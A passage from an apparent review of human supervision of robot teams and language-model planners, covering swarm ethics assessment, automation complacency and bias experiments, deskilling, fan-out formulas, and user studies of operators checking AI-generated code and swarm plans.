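An open-ended list of risks depends heavily on who writes it. Engineers write short ones in the ethics statements of their papers. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Wang, Wu and He (2025) list two risks of their cooperating LLM agents, bias inherited from training data and the environmental impact of the computing. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions physical danger, and bad plans when conditions differ from the model's training data.

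*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) applies ethical risk assessment to swarms, using categories set in advance by the British standard BS 8611. The standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The standard describes 20 hazards under four headings (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental), with advice on how to reduce each one and check that the measure has worked.

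The assessors go through the categories and ask what could go wrong. They write down each risk, rate it high, medium or low, and propose a mitigation. With a swarm, they have to consider both the individual robots and the swarm as a whole. Winfield and colleagues want the team to include people from outside engineering, such as community representatives and lawyers. In their scheme, these outsiders first hear the concept and can reject it outright. The team then assesses the written requirements and reviews that assessment after the engineers have designed and tested the swarm. If a risk is still unacceptable, the design has to change.

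The scheme also draws on Hunt and Hauert's ten questions about swarm safety. One of them, whether users can interact with the swarm to prevent unwanted behaviour, is about human control. None directly addresses whether people could still do the work without the swarm, or whether the swarm makes choices that people should make. The first question, whether this is an ethical use of a swarm, is broad enough to include both issues, but mainly assessors who already have them in mind would read it that way.

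### Thirty drones over California

One of the four worked cases in Winfield and colleagues is a fictional swarm of 30 large drones that patrols California around the clock for three months, detecting forest fires and dropping extinguishing agent on them. A small unit, the "swarm fire brigade", oversees the drones. The case covers robot teams and human supervision but no generative AI. Four of its nine entries bear on the supervisor's role:

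| Risk | Rating | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, crashes or drops in the wrong place | Medium | Verify each aircraft, give the swarm a safe fallback such as loitering, record flight data |
| Inappropriate trust in the swarm's ability to find and put out fires | Medium | Test thoroughly, and have firefighters and swarm work as a single team |
| The swarm puts out a fire without consent | High | Require human oversight before the swarm engages a fire |
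| Nobody knows who operates the swarm | Medium | Mark the drones clearly |

The entry about consent concerns controlled burns and barbecues. A camera can detect smoke, but whether anyone should put the fire out depends on who lit it and why, which the human approver must judge. Winfield and colleagues suggest two arrangements. In one, firefighters watch the video feed and approve each attack. In the other, members of the public mark a safe fire through an app. The first puts a person in the loop. If the app replaced that person, the drones could attack any unmarked fire, such as the barbecue of a family that forgot to use the app, without anyone having judged whether to put it out.

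Requiring approval from firefighters means that somebody has to watch the feed day and night for three months, and that a fire grows while the drones wait for an answer. The table also omits the risk that an approver who has said yes to every fire for weeks will stop looking closely, a lapse that Bainbridge's argument about vigilance would predict. An assessor could address this by rating each mitigation as a possible hazard, and the team could do so in the review after the design stage. Winfield and colleagues do say that they meant to highlight salient issues, not to analyse each case thoroughly.

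They do raise over-reliance, which suggests that human experts readily think of it when the work is dangerous. They advise treating the swarm as an aid to firefighters and not relying on it too much until testing has built up confidence in it. The danger they describe comes early, while the swarm is unproven. Deskilling, which the firefighting table also omits, would come later, after the swarm has earned that confidence and crews have had less reason to practise finding fires themselves.

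Winfield and colleagues consider human monitoring and the ability to intervene essential for any swarm in the real world, but they say that how people can understand and control large swarms still needs research. They cite work on "neglect benevolence", in which a swarm sometimes performs better with less human input, and other work in which well-used human input was central to the swarm's success. This complicates the recommendation to keep people active, because the swarm could perform worse if being active means sending it more commands. Setting priorities before a mission, or practising with the swarm switched off, would avoid that problem.

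In their case of delivery robots in a city, the human role could shrink in another way. The robots might assign people tasks such as loading and unloading, while other jobs might change from meeting customers to managing swarms "behind dull interfaces".

The assessment seems too optimistic about common-mode failure in teams that use generative AI. Winfield and colleagues write that a swarm has no common-mode failure point, because control is completely decentralised. That protects it against the loss of a robot or of a central controller. But identical robots running identical software share its faults, so a fire detector that mistakes morning mist for smoke could mislead all thirty drones at once. An LLM orchestrator would also reintroduce a central point of failure. An assessment of the flood search would need entries for both risks.

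### Ratings without a record

The ratings in these tables, such as "medium", are the assessors' judgements of likelihood. Winfield and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment of a robot swarm when they wrote, so they had no operating record from which to calculate how often firefighters trust such a swarm too much. They describe the process as subjective, with no guarantee of exposing every risk, and say that it succeeds only if the team thinks critically and creatively.

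The ratings are also a poor guide to priorities. The standard's definition of risk takes severity into account, but the tables rate only estimated likelihood. An unwanted drop on a barbecue is therefore rated high and a mid-air collision medium, so anyone working from high to low would address the drop before the collision.

The percentages in the household study count how often people wrote something down, so they don't measure how often it happens. "Reliability and recover" had one mention out of 61 in the first workshop, although breakdowns are probably among the most common problems for owners of household robots. Researchers looking for new ethical problems have little reason to write about breakdowns, which are already familiar.

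The possibility of a harm is often reason enough to add a test for it, such as a flood order that fails to mention an occupied nursing home. To decide whether to spend money on practice for the crews or on a better confirmation screen, a city also needs to know how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does.

Winfield and colleagues describe a way to collect some of those numbers once a swarm is flying. The operators log every robot's actions and every human intervention. A governance board, which can order changes, watches closely during a probationary period and relaxes its oversight only when unexpected behaviour has become rare enough. The same log would show how often the firefighter on duty refuses to approve an attack. If she has approved all 2,000 proposed attacks, the drones may be excellent or she may have stopped checking, and the board cannot tell which from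 the log alone. The board could test whether she is still checking by staging a few controlled burns where she ought to refuse an attack.

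## Experiments on complacency and loss of skill

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run laboratory experiments that resemble staging a fire that the firefighter should refuse. The psychologists give people an automated aid, make it fail on purpose and count how many failures people catch. Most of these experiments imitate cockpits or control rooms. They cover human supervision but not robot teams, and only the newest involve generative AI.

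### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether people check automation less carefully when its reliability never changes. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand. Software monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions itself, but people had to notice any it missed.

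*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of the two experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute period. For some participants, the software always caught the same number, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to respond.

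After the first 40 minutes, the people with changing automation were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed. The people with constant automation caught far fewer, and the gap grew as the sessions went on. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-automation group then improved, but still did worse than the others.

In the 1993 paper, people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only job, and it made no difference whether the reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy enough to see. People did worst when they had other work to do, so Bainbridge's description of a person losing concentration in front of a quiet display does not fit this experiment well.

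The experiment has two limitations. Participants may have neglected the gauges partly because the researchers told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel while software handled the gauges, although they were also told to supervise the software. Even the better automation missed one malfunction in eight, which no airline would accept. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could also be a problem at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they did not test any system that reliable.

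### Following wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. People make errors of omission when they miss something the aid did not flag, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice despite having better information. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people flying a simulator with and without an aid that could lead to both kinds of error. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

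Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short flights containing 100 events, such as passing a waypoint or seeing a gauge enter its red zone. Each event required pressing a particular button. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was correct for 88 events, failed to announce six and was wrong about six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

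When the aid was silent, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, and the students without it missed 0.18. When the aid was wrong, students followed it on an average of 3.92 of the six occasions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student never followed the wrong advice, and almost a quarter followed it all six times.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Over all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They gained about 11 on the events that the aid got right and lost about 6 on the twelve that it got wrong or missed. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the events that the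 aid missed but not of the full set.

Based on these figures, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five, assuming that people behave the same way at every level of reliability and that every error is equally serious. Neither assumption is safe. In a flood, for example, sending a drone down an empty street and leaving a nursing home until last each count as one error, but their consequences are very different.

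The scoring also makes the students without the aid look better than they were. Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as proof that a student had noticed a silent event. On the 88 ordinary events, where only a correct response counted, the students without the aid got 72 right, or 82%.

Excessive trust does not explain the errors very well. The students followed the aid, but afterwards they estimated that it had failed to announce about 19% of events, roughly three times the true figure. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, so their sense of who was responsible may explain the errors better.

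### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. The target drifts as soon as a person neglects the joystick, but usually nothing happens when she neglects a gauge that software is monitoring. She therefore checks the gauge less often, and each minute without a problem gives her more reason to ignore it. This would explain why the effect disappeared when the gauges were the only task, since nothing else competed for her attention.

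The same account covers errors of commission, which can happen in three ways. A person may follow the aid's advice without checking the other instruments. She may check them, see that they disagree, and decide that the aid is probably right. Or she may look at the contradicting gauge without registering what it shows. Only the first resembles laziness, and even then she may be working hard on something else. Skitka's students reported the same effort with the aid as without it.

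Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. An expert understands a reading better than a novice does, but still has to look at it, and also has other work to do. Outside aviation, radiologists at all levels of experience read mammograms less accurately when a diagnostic aid gives them wrong suggestions.

Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They are right that these cannot eliminate it, but one kind of training did reduce it in another of Skitka's experiments. Students who learned specifically about errors of omission and commission followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, against 3.84 after ordinary training. This training did not reduce the number of silent events they missed. Adding a second person to watch the screen made no significant difference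 to either kind of error.

Driving research fits the attentional account. A review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), concludes that drivers who take up other tasks while using either system have worse situation awareness than manual drivers.

The account also predicts that work with the joystick should have improved if attention moved there from the gauges, but this prediction has less support. In the 1992 report, the complacent group was no better at tracking or fuel management than the other group, and Skitka's students tracked the target no better with the aid than without it. These measures may have been too coarse to show a small gain, or some of the attention may have gone to something useless, such as daydreaming.

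### When checking less is sensible

A missed failure alone does not prove complacency. Anyone who checks a reliable system only occasionally will miss some failures, and checking everything would defeat the purpose of having the system.

Checking a plan is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the plan contains a mistake, *d* is the chance that the check will find it, *L* is the time lost if nobody finds it, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose that checking a flood plan takes the supervisor 30 seconds and finds half of all mistakes, and that an undetected mistake wastes 40 minutes of searching. If 1% of plans contain a mistake, a check saves an average of 12 seconds of searching, which is less than the 30 seconds it takes. If 5% do, it saves an average of 60 seconds and is worth making every time. The break-even point is 2.5%.

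The calculation is harder in practice than with invented numbers, because a supervisor doesn't know *p*, which probably varies from one order to the next, and she may have no common measure for the loss and the effort of checking. She learns about *p* mainly from the mistakes she notices, so if she stops checking, she loses most of the evidence she needs to decide whether to check.

Researchers have several ways to separate sensible neglect from under-checking. One is to vary the automation's reliability and see whether people adjust how often they check it. In the 1992 experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability should have checked the 56% version much more often than the 87.5% version. Their detection rates did not differ significantly, which counts against their having checked rationally. But the 24 participants were split among four arrangements, with only about six people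 in each, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

A second way is to make checking easy. The students in Skitka's experiment could verify any directive by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. That hardly seems sensible if they were trying to answer correctly. But they were taking part for course credit, and pressing the wrong button couldn't cause a real crash, so they may have had little reason to check.

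The strictest way to measure complacency is to work out beforehand which pieces of information would confirm or refute the aid's advice, and then record how many of them each person looks at. The researcher can then identify people who checked too little but were lucky, and people who checked properly but were still wrong. This method does not show how much checking was worth the effort, which depends on how serious a mistake would have been.

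### Whether more automation makes failures worse

An orchestrator does more than watch gauges, so it matters whether a failure does more damage when a machine does a larger share of the work. Researchers call this share the degree of automation. It rises when a machine goes from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or when it does more within any one of these stages.

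*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled the results of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had lost situation awareness. Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. An orchestrator that divides up the search would therefore be riskier than a program that only marks hazards on a map.

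In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for this trade-off among expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, and did not find it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that features of the simulation and the measures weakened that conclusion.

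The dispute is partly about method. In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They therefore doubt that anyone can deduce how people will perform in a control room from experiments on simpler tasks, and would prefer to develop principles by observing complex work. This seems too pessimistic, because people's attention is limited in any setting, including a control room. But laboratory experiments cannot settle whether limited attention leads to worse outcomes there.

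Both findings could be correct. A student watching four gauges has only one way to notice a failure. A nuclear operator may also have alarms, written procedures, colleagues and years of experience with how the plant normally behaves, so she could lose track of the automation and still notice when it fails. If this explanation is right, the trade-off should appear in the simulator when researchers remove those extra aids, and shrink in the laboratory when they add some.

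A convincing test would put experienced operators through the same realistic scenario at several degrees of automation, with failures that force them to take over the automated task. It would measure situation awareness separately from performance. It would also need enough operators to distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, perhaps using Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support "no effect". Expert operators are scarce, so recruiting enough of them may be the hardest requirement to meet.

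In the flood search, it matters how many independent ways the supervisor has to discover that the plan is wrong. A radio call from the nursing home would be one, unlike the model's own summary, which comes from the same software as the plan.

### What happens to skill

Complacency can set in within half an hour, but deskilling probably takes much longer. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 18 young adults had software do one of their three tasks for ten minutes and then did all three by hand again, while six others worked without automation throughout. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance, which is reassuring about short breaks from manual work, but the experiment did not test the effects of relying on automation over a career.

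*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even when they reported little recent practice. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Performance on these tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

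The study compares pilots at one point in time, so it cannot prove that they once had these skills and lost them. But the difference between manual and mental skills is worrying for anyone supervising a robot team, because that job is almost entirely mental. An incident commander who has let an orchestrator divide up districts for five years will still know how to use a radio, but she may have more trouble keeping track of twelve search areas and deciding which one to leave until later.

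In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. They looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some or all of the drop. The AI detects patterns in images and is not generative, so the result concerns dependence on automation in general.

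Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that language models could cause broader deskilling than calculators do. Someone who uses a calculator may become slower at mental arithmetic, but this is a narrow loss and calculators are very reliable. Language models can take over writing, reasoning and judgement, where their answers are less reliable and people need the same abilities to notice a bad one. The argument is plausible, and it matches the worry that a supervisor who no longer sets priorities will stop recognising bad ones. Ibrahim and colleagues raise deskilling as a concern but do not measure it.

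### People overseeing a language model

The older experiments gave people a reference that was always right, such as the gauge Skitka's students could look at. A language model's output is often several paragraphs or a page of code, with nothing beside it to show the correct answer, and it may be only partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models express errors in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, and that users can mistake polish for reliability.

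Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people catch such errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming worked with an agent that wrote code directly into a file. Each completed six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that no check caught. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

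One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the balance should then be zero, but running the supplied example might not.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In the other 43 cases they handed in faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

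Few of these failures came from doing nothing, since participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each check could have revealed, which is close to the strict method of comparing what people look at with what they need to see. In 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not realise what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

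The time participants spent on a silent defect was a better sign of whether they would catch it than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. On the defects they resolved, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, probably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably indicate whether someone would catch a defect, which suggests that a wristband may not be able to warn of an inattentive supervisor.

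Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, one good plan could undo the caution that a bad plan produced. It would also fit the 1993 result that people stayed alert when the automation's reliability kept changing.

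The 39% catch rate is a poor guide to other work because it depends on which defects were chosen. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The agent's code was also wrong in four of the six tasks, which probably made participants more suspicious than usual. After seeing their results halfway through, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, and one reported suspecting a trap. On the other hand, participants had little at stake. One said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more carefully if the work had been more serious.

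The experiment also lacked a group that wrote the code without an agent. Such a group might have made more mistakes than the agent's users let through, just as Skitka's students without an aid made more mistakes over all 100 events than those with one. The study does measure how often a person's approval meant that the work was sound, which a city would need to know if it relied on a "confirm" button. A flood plan can also fail without any warning on the supervisor's screen, for example when the path planner finds every route free of collisions but the nursing home is still last in the queue.

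Skill at the underlying task appeared to help. Participants who called themselves beginners at Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of generative AI said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". One person's impression does not show that skills decline, but if they do, these results suggest that practice in supervising an agent will not make up for the loss, and an incident commander would need to keep planning some searches herself.

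## Experiments with one supervisor and many robots

In most of those experiments, each person had one automated system to check. But the supervisor of a robot team cannot attend to every robot at once, so some robots must carry on alone or wait. Researchers have studied this problem for more than twenty years, at first by asking how many robots one person can handle. Most of their work does not involve generative AI, but two recent user studies combine it with robot teams and human supervision.

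### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively. Estimating it requires two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can be expected to perform acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to bring it back up to standard. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) showed how the two times together limit team size.

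Suppose a drone can search for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 10 seconds. Once the supervisor has dealt with this drone, she has 60 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough time to help six others. Counting the first drone, she can handle seven:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 60/10 + 1 = 7

Seven drones is the most the supervisor can handle, and it leaves her no spare time. Each drone takes 10 seconds out of every 70, so with seven she could not answer the radio without letting one of them fall below standard. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five drones would keep the supervisor busy 71% of the time, so by that rule she should have four. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in which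 several operators shared a set of robots, also suggests that people may be more effective below their full capacity.

The formula applies to identical robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. In the flood search, suppose that each of the eight drones can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, while each of the four ground vehicles can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 20. Attending to the other seven drones and the four vehicles takes 150 seconds, which is 30 seconds longer than a drone can work alone, so the team fails the test. With two fewer vehicles, it takes 110 seconds and the team passes. The test is a little too strict, because the supervisor could leave some of the vehicles until after she has returned to the drone.

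Crandall and colleagues estimate both times from experiments with a single robot. They give the person a second task and record how quickly the robot's performance falls while the person is busy and how quickly it recovers afterwards. The researchers must also choose what level of performance is acceptable. Higher standards and cluttered surroundings both shorten the neglect time, which lowers the fan-out. A claim that one person can handle seven drones therefore means little unless it specifies the place and the standard. A drone that must photograph every window of a school will need attention sooner than one that only maps the edge of the water.

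### Robots that wait

The formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time (WT), which has two sources. A robot may have to queue while she deals with another, or it may wait because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Waiting lengthens the time it takes to restore a robot to standard, so it belongs with the interaction time:

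FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds, the result falls from seven drones to 60/(10 + 20) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell still intend this as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a given person could control.

Queues are fairly easy to model, because if two robots need help at once, the second waits for as long as the first one takes. Unnoticed problems are harder to model, because an operator can take anything from seconds to minutes to recognise one. Problems that develop slowly, such as a navigation system that drifts until the drone is searching the wrong street, are presumably easier to miss than a single event such as an engine failure.

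To estimate the waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones started with planned routes, and the operator watched them, changed the plan when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired the weapons. Including waiting time reduced the estimated capacity by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused more of the waiting than queues did. The reduction was still 36% under "management by exception", in which the software acts unless the operator objects. That arrangement should remove most of the queuing, but not the delays that occur when the operator doesn't notice a problem.

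These percentages describe a calculated limit. The simulation always had four drones, so it did not test how people's performance changes as the team grows.

### What the formula misses

Cummings and Mitchell list boredom and complacency among the reasons an operator may lose track of a vehicle. In their model, however, this only causes a delay, which ends when the operator notices the problem. A supervisor who approves a bad plan may never notice that it is bad. Every robot may also perform well by the model's standard while the nursing home is still waiting.

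Careless approval can even raise the fan-out. Suppose the supervisor usually spends most of the 10 seconds of interaction reading a proposed plan, but instead stops reading and presses "confirm" after two seconds. The original formula then gives 60/2 + 1 = 31 drones instead of seven. Strictly, an interaction counts only if it brings the robot back up to standard, but a quick "confirm" meets this condition if the standard covers only how well the drone flies and searches. Adding waiting time corrects the result only if somebody else records the problems the supervisor missed.

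Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate the number of robots one person can control (the fan-out) to a robot's activity time, the time it can act effectively before it needs a new command. This can be much longer than anyone would want to leave the robot unwatched. An orchestrator widens this gap because it keeps giving the robots new commands. They could stay active for hours, and a fan-out based on activity time would be very large, even though a person should still check where the robots are going.

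The formula also assumes that the robots are independent, so that no robot can do another's job and none affects another's performance. A robot team meets neither condition. Coordinating robots can add to the supervisor's work, for instance when two of them block the same road, but it can also reduce it, because one order may move a whole group. In field trials for OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, one person directed a very large swarm. That person's workload depends more on the number of groups and orders to track than on the number of robots. A successful trial of this kind shows that one person can get a large swarm through a mission. The organisers would have had to include bad plans to test whether that person would spot them.

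A swarm needs time to settle after an order, and an operator who intervenes too early can split it into disconnected groups, so more attention doesn't always help. The supervisor has to know when to leave the swarm alone, but it is hard for an observer to tell whether a supervisor is waiting deliberately or not paying attention.

### Workload and awareness in mock disasters

This research has not produced a single figure for the largest team one person can manage. In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled between one and twelve aircraft, or between one and eight ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. In a recent paper on swarms, Chen, Zhu and colleagues write that performance suffers at about three robots. But the work they cite for this appears, from its title, to be about scheduling robots that need recharging, so the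 figure needs better support.

Experiments more often measure how hard the work feels, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In this questionnaire, people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Researchers often convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a heavier workload.

Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, tested whether better information reduces operators' workload. They used one real robot and no language model. Participants searched an outdoor disaster site for victims while judging whether pairs of 3D shapes were identical or mirror images. They could drive the robot themselves or let it follow a set route. Each person did two five-minute runs, one with on-screen scores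 for radiation, sensor noise and signs of human activity, such as scattered belongings.

Among the 14 people in the analysis, the scores reduced reported workload and increased people's trust in their own picture of the situation. People also reacted faster when something changed. They did not find significantly more victims, but each run had only two, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The faster reactions are less impressive because a sound went off whenever a score rose and the researchers had advised participants to take manual control in such situations.

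The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues describe no runs in which the scores were wrong, so they could not tell whether people would have trusted wrong scores just as much. They also excluded a participant who never used the autonomous mode and said she had "zero trust in any robot system". This removed one of the people most likely to doubt the display, though excluding her makes sense in a study of how people switch between modes.

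In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues measured awareness separately from workload. In each of eight pairs, one person flew a drone and the other drove a ground robot with an arm in a simulated nuclear power station. They had to find and shut off a radiation source and then rescue a dummy. Pairs who sat together and shared a display finished in 292.8 seconds on average, compared with 351.6 seconds for pairs who shared a display but sat apart and 385.1 seconds for pairs who sat together with separate displays.

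Sitting apart raised the average workload score from 38.2 to 57.7. Kenan and colleagues conclude that being in the same room mainly kept workload down, while the shared display mainly helped partners stay aware of each other's situation. If so, changing the control room could make the work feel easier without making anyone better informed. Each robot in the experiment had its own operator, which Kenan and colleagues say is how real critical missions usually work, and there were no automated plans to check.

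### A language model between one person and forty robots

A language model lets the supervisor approve or correct a plan for many robots at once, so her workload may depend more on how often the plan changes than on how many robots carry it out. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, tested such a system in a simulated chemical plant with fires, leaks and casualties.

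Before the mission, experts write its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. One rule puts rescuing trapped or poisoned people ahead of every other task. Software works out which task orders the rules allow. An LLM then breaks each task into steps, such as finding water, fetching it and spraying the fire, and a conventional solver assigns the steps to robots. The operator can correct detections from the camera images, discuss a plan with the LLM, drag tasks from one robot to another or draw an area to explore.

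A rule that gives priority to people who cannot walk would protect the nursing home only if somebody thought of it beforehand, and the same is true of the twenty-minute limit for care homes.

In one 11-minute simulation, a single operator supervised 40 robots, which carried out 41 tasks made up of 155 steps. The operator performed 140 operations through the interface, an average of one every 4.7 seconds, though Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse. Many of these operations were probably quick confirmations of something a camera had recognised, and several may have been part of one decision. Even so, the operator would have had little time to consider whether the plan had left anything out.

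Chen and colleagues recruited 18 volunteers for their user study, three of them with relevant professional expertise. After standard training, the volunteers worked through three scenarios of increasing difficulty while sensors recorded their heart rate and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating. Non-specialists needed 48 seconds to plan with the system and 101 seconds to plan by hand. Plan quality, which the researchers scored against experts' own solutions, rose from 7.9 to 9.0 with the system.

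Workload fell, though it is unclear by how much. The abstract reports a 49% drop in "physiological stress", but in the results this figure comes from the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Elsewhere in the results, perceived workload fell from 2.6 to 2.3 (11.5%) and psychological stress fell by 11.2%.

Heart rate and skin conductance stayed fairly steady while plans ran smoothly and rose when a plan failed, for instance when the robots could not find an extinguisher and the operator had to direct a search for an alternative or go back to the LLM. This fits Bainbridge's prediction that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the person with the hard part. Participants' heart rates were still lower with the system than without it, so it did not make the hard part worse than doing everything by hand. But the average does not show these rises in stress, and a control room that sets its staffing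 by average workload could be short of people when several plans fail together.

Operators could also see these failures. If a plan sends the robots to the wrong building first but runs smoothly, there is no reason to expect the operator's pulse to change.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that human checking improves the plans. When they removed human verification, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the average number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4, so the checkers must have corrected a good deal. The comparison doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed, and the paper's main text doesn't describe any test that used deliberately wrong plans to count how many they caught. It is also unclear from the main text whether the volunteers or more experienced operators did the checking.

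Specialists among the volunteers intervened 1.1 times on average and ended up with a plan quality of 9.8, while non-specialists intervened 0.3 times and reached 9.0. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the non-specialists' unfamiliarity with the subject. With only three specialists, this is a weak result, but it suggests that a supervisor's workload may be low because they don't know what could be wrong with a plan for a chemical fire, and so have less to check. A city that hired supervisors without rescue experience, on the grounds that the LLM supplies the knowledge, might get good workload scores for this reason.

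The trial with real robots had many more operators per robot. Three operators shared two drones, four ground vehicles and two legged robots, fewer than three robots each, on a model site of 16 by 14 metres. Each operator intervened 16 times in ten minutes, or about once every 38 seconds. The robots completed all eight tasks. This supports the claim that the software works outside a simulation, but does not yet show that one person could supervise 40 real machines with it.

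### Fourteen orders for two robot arms

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for taking apart electric-car batteries with two robot arms. The user types a request for each arm, such as removing one particular cell. One LLM then produces six candidate lists of parts to remove, including any screws or cables that have to come off first. Another run of the model picks a list that follows the rules, and a simple program deletes from it any part that the cameras have not detected. The user reads the result and presses "Go".

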